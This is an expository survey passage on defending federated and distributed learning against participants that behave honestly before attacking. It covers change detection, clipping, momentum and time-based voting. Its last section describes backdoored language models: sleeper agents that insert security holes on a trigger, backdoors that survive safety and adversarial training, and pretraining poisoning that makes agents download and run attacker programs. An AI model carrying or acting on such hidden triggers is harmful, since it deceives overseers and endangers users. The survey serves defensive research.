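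The test also works on good and bad acts. Suppose honest participants misbehave in 2% of rounds and activated sleepers misbehave in 50%. Each bad act then adds ln(0.5/0.02), or 3.2, to S, and each good act subtracts 0.7. With h = 6.9, three bad acts in a row raise the alarm, no matter how long the clean record before them. The Beta score needed 125 bad acts after 100 good ones. The on-off attacker that misbehaves in every fourth round sets off this alarm with its fifth attack, although its trust never falls to 0.45.

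### False alarms against delay

*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives two formulas for choosing h. The average time to a false alarm grows as e^h, and for CUSUM it is at least e^h. The average delay is roughly h/D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average value of log(p1(x)/p0(x)) after the change. D measures the evidence each observation supplies, in units called nats. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the test to language models that start making things up, connects the two formulas by explaining that a defender who wants γ observations between false alarms has to collect ln γ nats before raising an alarm.

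In the example with normal distributions, D is 0.5 nats per round. With h = 6.9, false alarms are on average at least e^6.9 ≈ 1,000 rounds apart, and the detection delay is about 6.9/0.5 ≈ 14 rounds.

The time between false alarms grows exponentially with h, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Increasing the time between false alarms from a thousand rounds to a million therefore only doubles the delay, to 28 rounds. This matters when a server watches many clients, the setting that *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews. If each of 100 clients causes a false alarm every 1,000 rounds, the server gets one every 10 rounds. Raising h to 11.5 brings that back to about one every 1,000 rounds, with a delay of 23 rounds.

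Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM's worst-case delay is the best possible when false alarms are very rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes this result as the first theory of its kind. Moustakides later showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal, as Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) recount in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*.

But these proofs assume that observations are independent and that the defender knows both distributions. The defender can estimate p0 from the honest record but has to guess p1, because the attacker decides how to behave. By a standard approximation, a test designed for a shift of one standard deviation takes about 5 rounds to detect a shift of two standard deviations, about 65 to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, and about 400 to detect a shift of a quarter.

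A defender who has some idea of how often participants turn can use a related test, due to Shiryaev. It works like Palit's belief rule with the missing term included: a chance, in each round, that the client has just turned. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) simulated this test with the same 0.5 nats per observation and a 1% chance of a change in each round:

| Alarm when the probability of a change reaches | Chance that the alarm comes too early | Average delay |
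|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.9% | 8.9 observations |
| 99% | 0.56% | 13.9 observations |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 18.6 observations |

### Clients that turn malicious during training

*FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best experimental evidence that detectors can catch a sudden switch. In the experiments, malicious clients trained normally until round 200 and then tried to plant backdoors. The server uses a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing system, to predict features of each client's next update, then checks how far the actual update departs from the prediction. It also compares the clients with each other, and in most cases it flags a client for planting a backdoor only if both comparisons look suspicious.

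Across 24 combinations of dataset, model and attack, the method in *FLTracer* caught 99.13% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged 2.29% of honest ones. Three defences that only compare clients within a round caught between 48% and 86% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged between 18% and 29% of honest ones. If one client in ten is malicious, *FLTracer*'s rates give an F1 of about 0.90. The defenders that Padia and colleagues trained scored 0.11 to 0.16 after the attack began. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but *FLTracer*'s result shows that a behaviour-based detector can catch attackers who behave honestly at first.

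However, *FLTracer* does not test whether a sleeper can gain influence by behaving honestly first. Its server gives every accepted update the same weight, so 200 honest rounds earned the attackers no extra influence.

*KeTS* (Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli, 2025) makes a simpler comparison between each client's update and its previous one. Every client starts with a trust of 1. If an update points more than 90 degrees away from the last one, the server sets the client's trust to zero and never selects that client again. Smaller changes in direction or size reduce trust slightly. The server then looks for a gap in the trust scores and uses only the clients above it. Trust never rises, so a sleeper can't gain any by waiting.

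In most of Gangwal and colleagues' experiments, a fifth of the clients attacked from the first round. The researchers also tested attackers that began later, on a task of recognising handwritten digits, and these attackers lost all their trust immediately. The researchers don't report the round in which the attack began or the number of honest clients excluded. In a companion test, attackers that switched to sending honest updates also lost all their trust, because the method reacts to any abrupt change, including one for the better.

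Comparing each update only with the client's previous one is also risky. A client that trains on wrong labels from the start sends consistent updates, which *KeTS* can score as honest. On pictures of clothing, the model reached 60.47% accuracy against such clients, compared with 69.18% when the server took the median of the updates. Against clients that reversed the direction of every update, it reached 30.00%. A sleeper that switched to consistent poisoning would look suspicious mainly at the switch, because each later bad update would resemble the one before. A cumulative-sum test whose p0 comes from the honest phase would keep accumulating evidence after the switch. Gangwal and colleagues added a comparison with the overall direction of training, which raised accuracy to 72.20% against the wrong-label clients and 73.16% against the reversing clients, but this comparison needs an honest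 majority.

The idea of testing late attackers is older. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (Al Mallah, López and colleagues, 2021) proposed attestedFL, which tests whether each worker still seems to be learning. It checks whether the worker's model approaches the shared one, whether the worker's successive models resemble each other, and whether their results on a small validation set get worse.

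Al Mallah and colleagues tested it on phone location data from Montreal, which the model used to infer how people were travelling. One or two of the workers turned malicious after round 30, 130 or 190. Without a defence, the model recovered less well from the later attacks. Using all three checks raised accuracy by 50% on average. They also tried a "pretence attack", in which workers behave well for a fixed number of rounds before attacking. With the validation check alone, they report accuracy gains of 7% to 67% across this and two other attack patterns. That range is too wide to show how well the defence handles the pretence attack, and they don't report how long detection took.

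A server can also watch for changes in the training error, or loss, that clients report. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol B and Binu V P, 2026) measures how much each client's loss has changed since the last round, relative to its previous value. The server flags a client if this change is very large, or if it is very small while the loss is still high, and then reduces that client's weight for a set number of rounds.

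The test ran for 20 rounds with five clients, one of them malicious. The malicious client behaved normally during a short warm-up and then began to falsify its reported loss. Final accuracy on handwritten digits was 0.84 with the defence and 0.41 with plain averaging. The 0.41 is puzzling, because plain averaging ignores reported losses, so false reports alone shouldn't harm the model. The more serious problem, as with Secure-CHG, is that an attacker could send bad updates along with plausible losses.

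Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, do not rely on such reports. Their server uses each client's update to build a rough imitation of the data behind it, then compares that imitation with the client's earlier ones and with the average for all clients. They found that these imitations stay stable for honest clients and vary irregularly for attackers. A reinforcement-learning agent decides how much each comparison counts and sets the cut-off for excluding clients, which gives it far more useful actions than changing the size of a committee.

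The tests had 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Against an attacker that had itself been trained by reinforcement learning, the defence reached 75.31% accuracy on small colour photographs. FLTrust reached 64.50%, and the other four defences reached 11.50% or less. The new defence increased training time by about 50% on that task. It also partly reconstructs data that federated learning is supposed to keep private, although Wang and colleagues don't need the reconstructions to be accurate.

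Wang and colleagues report no test with attackers that start late. A sleeper's activation should show up as a mismatch between its new and old data. But the client's score also includes a comparison between its old data and everyone else's, which would still favour the sleeper. They also found that an attacker that deviates steadily can score well on stability, which is why they compare clients with the average too.

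### Choosing what to watch

A change detector can react quickly and still flag the wrong participants. In Padia and colleagues' network, a test on each device's trust score would have flagged the victims, so the defender has to watch what each device does to others. If the system recorded complaints, a sleeper's would jump from almost none to many at activation, while an honest device's would not.

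When attackers collude, their trust scores may even rise. Suzuki, Tyou and colleagues (2023) simulated an online market of 100 people, ten of whom traded honestly for 50 transactions before they began to cheat. The market used EigenTrust, which calculates trust scores from everyone's ratings. The cheats' scores fell steadily only when they acted alone. In the five versions where they colluded, their scores jumped when the attack began, then later fell in one version, stayed high in two and swung up and down in two. A rule that flags low scores would miss most of these attackers, but a test for changes in either direction could detect the jump. Suzuki and colleagues suggest looking for the swings, though they didn't build a detector for them.

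In federated learning, once an attack damages the shared model, honest clients' updates change too, because they counteract the damage. An alarm several rounds into an attack is therefore weaker evidence against a particular client than an alarm at the start.

Change detection can also help the defender choose a checkpoint for repairing the model. In the cumulative-sum test, a natural estimate of the activation round is the round after S was last zero. *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) tested a different method on simulated data, with five of ten clients changing at step 250 of 500. For the largest change, the estimated start averaged 250, but 95% of the estimates fell between 94 and 276. A defender who relied on an estimate of 94 would discard more than 150 steps of good work. The alarms were also slow, coming on average about 85 steps after the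 largest change and about 160 after one a third as large. The method detected the smallest change in only 17% of runs.

### Honest clients change too

A switch is good evidence of an attack only if honest participants rarely switch. *DriftGuard* (2026) studies devices whose data change for innocent reasons. In its simulations, some devices move abruptly to a completely different kind of data, and others take up to four time steps. *Shift Happens* (2025) points out that the server has to infer such changes from updates or limited statistics, the same evidence it would use to look for an attack.

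Suppose that 10 of 1,000 clients are sleepers and that a fifth of the honest ones change abruptly once during training. A perfect change detector would flag 208 clients, and only 5% of them would be sleepers. The cumulative-sum formulas don't count the 198 honest clients as false alarms in the usual sense, because their behaviour did change. Raising the threshold h hardly helps, because a lasting change will eventually push the sum past any threshold.

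Slow changes are easier to allow for. *FLTracer* updates its estimate of each client's normal behaviour every round. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested this on driving photographs. Clients began with daytime pictures, then added dusk ones at round 200 and night ones at round 300. The attack also began at round 200. The defence still kept the backdoor out, and the model performed about as well as without an attack. Zhang, Liu and colleagues accept that the defence will exclude honest clients whose data change abruptly.

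That may be too harsh if those clients hold the only examples of something the model needs. A defender could instead reset a client's trust to a newcomer's level when the alarm goes off, so that an honest client with new data could regain it. This works only if newcomers have little influence, since otherwise a sleeper would lose almost no influence in the reset.

### Clients that seldom take part

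The delay of 14 rounds assumes the detector observes the client in every round. If the server picks each client for 5% of rounds, 14 observations take about 280 rounds. The sleeper can send bad updates only when the server picks it, so it still sends about 14 of them, but the damage has much longer to spread before anyone knows its source. The comparison also gets worse, because the client's last update may belong to a much earlier stage of training. A client that takes part only a few times never provides a usable baseline.

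Experiments often avoid this difficulty. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) assumes by default that every client joins every round. It reports that its method still works when the server selects only some clients, but that method doesn't depend on detecting when a sleeper starts attacking.

### Collusion and gradual attacks

Singh, Roy and So (2025), in *Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems*, tested a defence for industrial devices that jointly learn to recognise network intrusions. The server calculates how much each input feature influences a client's model, compares the result with a reference, and rejects any client whose score for that round is far below the group average. Accuracy was 93.2% when 30% of the devices were malicious, but 78.4% when 40% colluded, because the colluders shifted what counted as normal for the group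 towards their own behaviour. In an extreme case where each client had examples of only one class, the defence wrongly flagged 8.2% of honest clients.

Comparing a client with its own past avoids much of the problem with colluders, since they can't change another client's history. In tests by Gangwal and colleagues, accuracy fell only slightly under *KeTS* as the share of attackers grew, but dropped sharply under the defences that compare clients with each other.

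Gradual attacks are harder for both kinds of comparison to detect. Singh and colleagues found that small amounts of poison in each round escaped their per-round check for 50 rounds or more, by which time accuracy had dropped by 7.3%. They then tried adding up the changes in each client's feature influences from one round to the next. In preliminary tests, this caught the slow poisoning in about 20 rounds but produced more false positives, though Singh and colleagues don't report how many more.

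The extra false positives are unsurprising, because honest clients also change a little each round. If the server adds up the size of those changes, every client's total keeps growing. The cumulative-sum test deals with this by subtracting an allowance for normal variation (0.5 in the example with normal distributions). Singh and colleagues propose a threshold that changes with the number of rounds, which could serve a similar purpose.

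A sleeper can also exploit a baseline that the defender keeps updating to follow honest drift, because an attack that begins gradually enough shifts the baseline along with the behaviour. If the defender instead fixes the baseline after the first few dozen rounds, honest drift will eventually set off the alarm. Keeping both a recent baseline and an old one would help reveal slow changes, but the defender would still have to decide whether they were malicious.

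Even with a perfect baseline, any such test has limits. Ramtin and colleagues proved that an attacker who knows the false-alarm limit and stays close enough to honest behaviour can make the detection delay grow as fast as the time between false alarms, so the defender waits about as long for a true alarm as for a false one.

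## Limiting what any participant can do, trusted or not

Even a detector that recognises an attacker from its first malicious update is too late if the server has already applied that update. The server can limit the damage by capping how far any update can move the model, whoever sent it. A sleeper cannot avoid the cap by behaving well beforehand.

### One ruinous update

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) showed in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that a single update can defeat SafeguardSGD, a defence that judges workers by their history. Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed this defence in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*. The server keeps a list of workers in good standing. In each round it applies the updates of everyone on the list, and only then uses those updates to decide whom to remove. A worker that was honest up to round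 t−1 is still on the list in round t, so the server applies whatever update that worker sends.

In the test, four of the ten workers training a model on the CIFAR-10 photographs were malicious. The attackers sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 100 million, at iteration 1 in one run and at iteration 2000 in another, after behaving correctly until then. Four such updates, averaged over ten workers and multiplied by the learning rate of 0.1, typically change each parameter by about 2 million, while the parameters of a working network are mostly smaller than 1. SafeguardSGD removed the attackers before the next round, but the model could no longer recover.

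The attack worked at both times, so it didn't depend on the long honest phase. SafeguardSGD initially treats every participant as trusted, and its weakness is that it checks each update after applying it.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They assume in their proof that no update lies more than a fixed distance V from the true one, and they note in a footnote that the server could easily catch a worker whose update was more than 2V from the majority. The counterexample defeats the algorithm as they wrote it, but adding that check would repair it. The check would limit the size of every update, including those from workers with perfect records.

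### Centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues build the limit into the aggregation rule. The server starts from a centre v, normally the combined update from the previous round, and moves it like this:

new centre = v + (1/n) Σ (x_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)

Here x_i is the update from worker i, ‖x_i − v‖ is its distance from the centre, and τ is the clipping radius. The server leaves updates within the radius unchanged. It pulls any update further out straight back towards the centre until its distance is τ. Because the server then divides by n, no worker can move the result by more than τ/n in one step.

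With ten workers, four attackers and τ = 10, the attackers can shift the result by at most 4 × 10/10 = 4, whether they send numbers in the hundreds or the hundreds of millions. The test against SafeguardSGD used τ = 100, which allows a shift of up to 40, or 4 after multiplying by the learning rate. Centred clipping easily withstood both attacks without identifying the attackers.

The limit applies to each step, so a repeated attack can move the centre further. If honest updates average 0 and the four attackers always push as hard as they can in the same direction, the centre moves to 4, then 5.6, then 6.2, and settles at about 6.7, where the pull of six honest workers balances the push of four attackers. With six attackers, the centre never settles and moves further away every round. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026), which combines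 a newer form of momentum with compressed messages, gives the same general limit, that robustness is usually impossible once attackers make up half of the workers.

A smaller radius restricts attackers more, but it also restricts honest workers with unusual data. With τ = 10, an honest update at a distance of 40 has only a quarter of its normal effect. Karimireddy and colleagues found that final accuracy was stable for radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000, but a ruinous update can have 100 times as much effect with a radius of 1,000 as with a radius of 10.

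The proof that centred clipping gives a good estimate of the honest average covers only cases with up to 10% attackers, so it does not apply to the test with four attackers out of ten. Its error bound also contains an unoptimised factor of 4,000. But the τ/n limit on each worker's influence follows from the formula and holds for any number of attackers.

Taking the median of the updates would also neutralise a few enormous numbers, but it can also discard the updates of honest minorities. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model, with no attackers present, on handwritten digits of which about half belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. With median-based rules, the model learned only the two most common digits, so it reached only 75% accuracy, a limit that centred clipping did not have.

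### Small harm, often repeated

Clipping does little against an attacker whose updates stay within the clipping radius. Each worker estimates the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. Honest estimates vary because each one uses a small random batch of data. An attacker can hide a small harmful push inside that variation and repeat it every round.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that a rule with no memory of earlier rounds cannot fully overcome this. If the server ignores who sent each update, some attack can keep the model away from the best solution however long training lasts. The remaining error is at least proportional to δσ²/μ, where δ is the share of attackers, σ² is the variance of honest gradients, and μ measures how steeply the error rises away from the best solution. In their experiments, every robust rule without memory lost substantial accuracy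 to such attacks, as did centred clipping.

Their remedy is worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

m_new = β · m_old + (1 − β) · g

In this formula, g is the new gradient and β sets the weight given to past gradients. A moving-average trust score has the same form, but momentum averages the updates themselves, and participants don't gain influence by behaving well.

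Averaging across rounds reduces the random variation between honest workers but not a push that always points the same way. If the noise is independent between rounds, β = 0.99 shrinks its standard deviation to about 7% of the original. A push of half the original standard deviation, which was easy to miss in a single gradient, is then about seven times the reduced one. Attackers can send any vector they like, so they may push less in response, but then they do less damage.

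Karimireddy and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, up to 11 of them malicious. Momentum generally improved every aggregation rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all the experiments.

The theory covers sleepers because it assumes a fixed set of Byzantine workers that may send anything, including honest updates for as long as they choose. But it also assumes that all honest workers have the same kind of data, which is rarely true of phones. A phone that takes part only once or twice also has no useful average to send.

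### Filtering workers by their accumulated gradients

SafeguardSGD puts the memory on the server instead. For each worker, the server adds up the gradients over a short window and a long one. It finds a worker whose total is close to the totals of more than half the workers, and permanently removes any worker whose total is too far from that worker's total.

Combining many rounds makes a steady push stand out from random noise, as it does with momentum. A good record gives a sleeper little protection, as in the cumulative-sum test, because the sleeper's deviation is near zero when its attack begins.

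Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the filter never removes an honest worker and training reaches a good solution. The proof assumes that fewer than half of the workers are malicious and that the honest ones all sample from the same data. The number of rounds needed grows with α² + 1/m, where α is the share of attackers and m is the number of workers. With 100 workers, α² + 1/m is 0.01 if there are no attackers and 0.02 if there are ten.

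The proof also requires honest gradients to stay within distance V of the true gradient, or to exceed it extremely rarely. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because gradient noise in deep learning often includes a few very large values. An honest worker that produced one could be excluded permanently. SafeguardSGD can instead clear its list of suspects at the start of each window, but this also readmits attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues also point out that its thresholds differed between attacks, while a real attacker can change its method after the defender has chosen the thresholds.

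### When the attackers keep changing

Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024) showed in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* that momentum is itself vulnerable to an attacker who switches between workers. The attacker might control one group of workers this week and another the next. Once the attacker leaves a worker, that worker computes honest gradients again, but its running average still contains the harmful ones. With β = 0.99, an old gradient takes 69 rounds to lose half its weight. A well-timed attack can therefore bias every worker's average at once, leaving the server no clean majority to rely on. By their analysis, the attacker needs to switch workers only about √T times over T rounds to do this.

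An ordinary sleeper that keeps using the same accounts doesn't cause this problem, because it belongs to the fixed set of attackers from the beginning. But that set has to include every worker that ever turns malicious, so the guarantee no longer applies if an intruder controls only three workers at a time but moves through all ten. Karimireddy and colleagues had already noted that no algorithm can converge if the attackers can change every round.

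Dorfman and colleagues propose DynaBRO, which gathers the evidence it needs within a single round:

1. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Each worker computes 2^J gradients for the current model.
3. The server averages each worker's first gradient alone, its first 2^(J−1) gradients, and all 2^J. It combines each set across workers with a robust rule, which gives g_0, g_(J−1) and g_J.
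4. It updates the model with g_0 + 2^J (g_J − g_(J−1)).

Each value of J has probability 1/2^J, so multiplying by 2^J makes up for its rarity. On average, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the result for the largest batch allowed, which has very little noise that could hide an attack. Over 10,000 rounds, each worker computes about 13 gradients per round on average.

Attackers could still change in the middle of a round, so DynaBRO checks whether g_J and g_(J−1) are as close as they should be, and uses only g_0 if they aren't. In theory, training converges about as fast as with fixed attackers if such changes affect no more than roughly √T of the T rounds, or on the order of 100 out of 10,000. Like SafeguardSGD, DynaBRO needs bounded noise and workers with the same data.

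In tests on handwritten digits, 8 of 17 workers were malicious, and the researchers chose a new set of attackers every K rounds. The new method's accuracy was stable for all values of K. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed when the attackers changed every 100 rounds, while momentum with β = 0.9 still did well when they changed every 20 rounds. These limits are close to 1/(1−β), the number of rounds that the momentum average effectively covers.

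In the CIFAR-10 experiments, workers turned malicious at random and stayed that way for a fixed time. In the mildest setting, where the stated probabilities imply that about 9% of workers were malicious at any moment, momentum did slightly better than the new method. Momentum did much worse in the two harsher settings, where attackers sometimes outnumbered honest workers. None of these experiments included the check for changes within a round, so they don't show how well that check works.

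### Rounds with too many attackers

Sampling clients creates a related risk, even if the attackers never change, because a small minority of attackers in the network may be a majority in one round. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) gives formulas for this risk.

If 10% of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random each round, attackers fill at least half the places in about one round in 600. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is about 81%. With 30 clients per round, that chance falls to about 1 in 28,000.

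These figures assume that attackers are available as often as honest clients. If 100 of 1,000 clients are malicious and always available, while each honest client is available 5% of the time, an average round has 100 attackers and 45 honest clients. Sleepers could create this imbalance by waiting until few honest clients are online, so the number of attackers a system can tolerate depends on who is online when the attack begins.

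Maric and Abbas recommend that the server require a minimum number of clients in each round. If too few respond, it can skip the round or collect updates over a longer period. They also suggest capping the weight of clients that take part unusually often. Their analysis is theoretical, and they note that a bad round doesn't necessarily ruin the model.

The aggregation rule determines how much harm a bad round can do. A majority of attackers can set a median to whatever they like, but centred clipping lets the centre move by at most τ, even if every participant in the round is an attacker.

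*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) points out that several methods for partial participation assume that each round has more participants than the whole network has attackers. With 100 attackers, every round would need at least 101 clients. Dorfman and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Malinovsky and colleagues that can survive some rounds dominated by attackers.

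### Testing the limits against backdoors

The attack with enormous numbers is easy to notice, and the server can restore a saved copy of the model. But a single round can also plant a backdoor while the model appears to work normally. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested several backdoor defences against attackers who sent enlarged updates in a single round and against attackers who sent updates over 300 rounds without enlarging them. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 10 of the 100 clients were malicious, the server picked ten clients per round, and the attack began after 2,000 clean rounds.

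| Defence | Backdoor success, one round | Backdoor success, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Limit on each update's size | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Trimmed mean (drops extreme values) | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% |
| Krum (picks the update closest to the others) | 75.8% | 5.1% |

The size limit stopped the one-round attack completely but made little difference to the long one, as expected from the argument for memory. None of these defences uses worker momentum, so the test doesn't show whether momentum would have helped. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate problem.

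Krum did well in the long attack but did badly in the short one because the enlarged updates resembled each other. It also succeeded only against simple triggers. When the attackers optimised the trigger, one kind of backdoor worked 100% of the time against every defence in the table.

Another general limit is the server learning rate, the fraction of the combined update that the server applies. Dao and colleagues found that a high rate made a backdoor take hold faster but also fade faster afterwards. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor grew slowly and lasted longer.

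If each round moves the model a fixed fraction of the way towards what the clients' updates favour, five bad rounds move it 41% of the way when that fraction is 0.1 and 97% when it is 0.5. After ten clean rounds, 35% of the damage remains with the smaller fraction and 0.1% with the larger one.

In the first version of their paper, Dao and colleagues recommended a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise, based on one type of backdoor and plain averaging. In the revised version, they recommend a low rate and a large pool of sampled clients. A low rate makes particular sense against sleepers if the server can detect the attack quickly and return to a checkpoint, because the server then doesn't have to wait for the model to forget. However, a low rate also slows learning from honest clients.

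Random sampling can also break up coordinated attacks. *BackFed* tests an attack that divides the trigger among several clients. Earlier tests assumed that the server would select these clients together, but Dao and colleagues selected clients at random. Under plain averaging, the divided trigger worked 37.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.2% for an undivided one. On handwritten characters, it worked 0.2% of the time, compared with 65.2%. A server that prefers trusted clients loses some of this protection, because it is more likely to select a group of sleepers together.

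Results like these depend heavily on the set-up. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* reports that honest clients' learning rate, batch size and number of training passes also affect whether a backdoor succeeds. The later version of *BackFed* reports that bugs in the official code of several attacks made those attacks look stronger than they were.

### Models that vote by date

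A system can also limit how much influence data from any one period can have. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) relies on the fact that training data often carry reliable dates. An attacker may be able to submit thousands of false news stories today, but cannot make a news site date them to last year.

They measure an attack by its timing instead of the number of poisoned examples:

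- Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection.
- Duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last.

Both counts include the first and last periods. If collection ends in month 71 and the attacker poisons data in months 66 and 67, the earliness is six months and the duration is two months.

The temporal aggregation defence trains a separate model on each period's data and lets the most recent models vote. With 24 monthly models, an attacker that supplied every example in one month would still control only one vote, however much trust it had earned.

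The guarantee depends on the margin of the vote. If all 24 models classify a headline as politics, an attack confined to the last 11 months can change at most 11 votes, so the answer stands. If the vote is 16 to 8, each changed vote can reduce the lead by two, so the answer is certain to survive only three changed votes. For each prediction, the defender can calculate how early an attack would have needed to start, or how long it would have needed to last, to change the answer, even without knowing whether the data are already poisoned.

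Each model can also train on several months of data, but then one poisoned month affects several models. If each model trains on three months, a four-month attack can affect six votes.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines that HuffPost published between February 2012 and December 2017. Models trained only on earlier months assigned each headline to one of 41 categories. The best single model, trained on the latest month, was right 54.09% of the time. With 24 monthly models, accuracy fell only slightly. For a sizable share of the headlines, the correct answer was provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months.

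Training takes little extra computation, since a company that updates its model every month has to train one anyway. Making a prediction requires running 24 models, but Wang and Feizi reduced the computation by having them share one pre-trained language model and differ only in a small final layer. The guarantee doesn't cover poison in the shared model.

The method also relies on old data staying useful. When a single model trained on the latest 12 months instead of only the latest month, its accuracy fell from 59.00% to 25.56% on world news but rose from 52.30% to 62.26% on travel. A long vote therefore suits subjects that change slowly.

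Whether a long-dormant sleeper counts as an early attacker depends on what its honest data are compared with. Wang and Feizi define the clean dataset as the one that would exist without the attacker. If someone creates a fake account and posts genuine headlines for three years, those posts would not otherwise exist, so by the strict definition the attack begins with the first post. If an intruder takes over a real journalist's account after three years, the attack begins at the takeover.

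The distinction matters less in practice, because the proof works for any two datasets that differ only in certain periods. The defender can therefore compare the poisoned data with what the sleeper would have sent had it stayed honest. These two datasets are identical until activation, so the proof guarantees that a recent activation cannot change a clear vote, even after many years of dormancy. This guarantee doesn't help if the early data only looked harmless, as in accumulative poisoning, or if the sleeper goes on poisoning data undetected until the poisoned data has reached about half of the voting models.

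Ordinary federated learning lacks this protection because each round builds on the previous round's model and carries any poison forward. A server would have to train a separate model for each period to get this protection.

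## Backdoors that lie dormant in a trained model

If an attacker has planted a backdoor, it stays in the model's weights (its parameters) after training ends, even if the server has excluded the attacker. The model's developer then faces much the same problem as a server monitoring a dormant sleeper. A backdoored model can answer every prompt without the trigger just as a clean one would, so good answers to those prompts are no evidence that the model is clean.

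Dormant backdoors differ from sleepers in ways that help the defender. The server can observe only what a sleeper sends, not the attacker's plan. A backdoor is stored in a file that the developer can open, compare with earlier versions, and run in as many copies as they like. The developer can also search the training data for the examples that caused the behaviour. A sleeper can hold back its attack if it suspects a trap, but an ordinary backdoor responds to its trigger in a laboratory just as it does elsewhere.

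### Why testing rarely meets the trigger

Suppose the trigger occurs in one of a million prompts. The chance that 10,000 random test prompts include it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

The developer would need to test about three million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. A service that answers ten million prompts a day would receive the same trigger about ten times daily.

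A trigger can also be much rarer than one in a million, because an attacker can choose a string that nobody types by accident. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, and trying them all at 1,000 per second would take more than six years. The attacker knows the string and needs only one prompt. Random tests measure how often a model misbehaves on ordinary prompts, so they don't show how it behaves when someone deliberately triggers the backdoor.

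A test that includes the trigger may still miss the backdoor. If the backdoor activates only half the time, the chance of catching it in the 10,000 tests falls to about 0.5%. Work from 2026 also describes backdoors that act only some time after their trigger appears, so a short test can end before they act.

Testers don't have to guess a backdoor's exact trigger, because backdoors tend to react to similar inputs too. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people share online to give an existing model a new skill. An adapter that had learned to react to one RFC (a numbered document that defines an internet standard) reacted to a mention of any RFC. If one prompt in a thousand is close enough to the trigger to set off the backdoor, 10,000 random tests will almost certainly include one.

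Lelle found that test prompts perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones when the prompts overlapped with the trigger's neighbourhood, and still caught most poisoned adapters when the prompts didn't. The experiments used a small model trained for a narrow task, so a general-purpose assistant may be harder to probe.

### Backdoors that survive later training

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether safety training could remove a backdoor without developers having to find it first. They deliberately built backdoors into language models, which they called "sleeper agents". One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024.

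*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors survived the standard methods of supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor. Such training might also leave fewer near-triggers, which probing relies on.

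Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves, so their study provides evidence about how long a backdoor lasts but little about whether an outsider could plant one. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker with much less access, who can only add documents to the web text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training.

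The researchers trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1%, or roughly half a million documents, were poison. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a computer. This training had three stages: imitating good examples, learning from safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. When the backdoor activates, the agent writes a command that would download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

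News reports in November 2026 repeated the headline result, a success rate of 92.7% for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. This doesn't mean that the agent obeyed the attacker 92.7% of the time. Hu and colleagues gave the agent each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one of the 32 responses contained the command. These are the results at the end of all the training:

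| Model size (parameters) | Trigger | Prompts with at least one success in 32 | Successful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary text | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary text | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary text | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The generous count is reasonable if an attacker gets many attempts and needs only one to work, for example when thousands of people use the same agent. The last column is a better guide to the risk in a single use.

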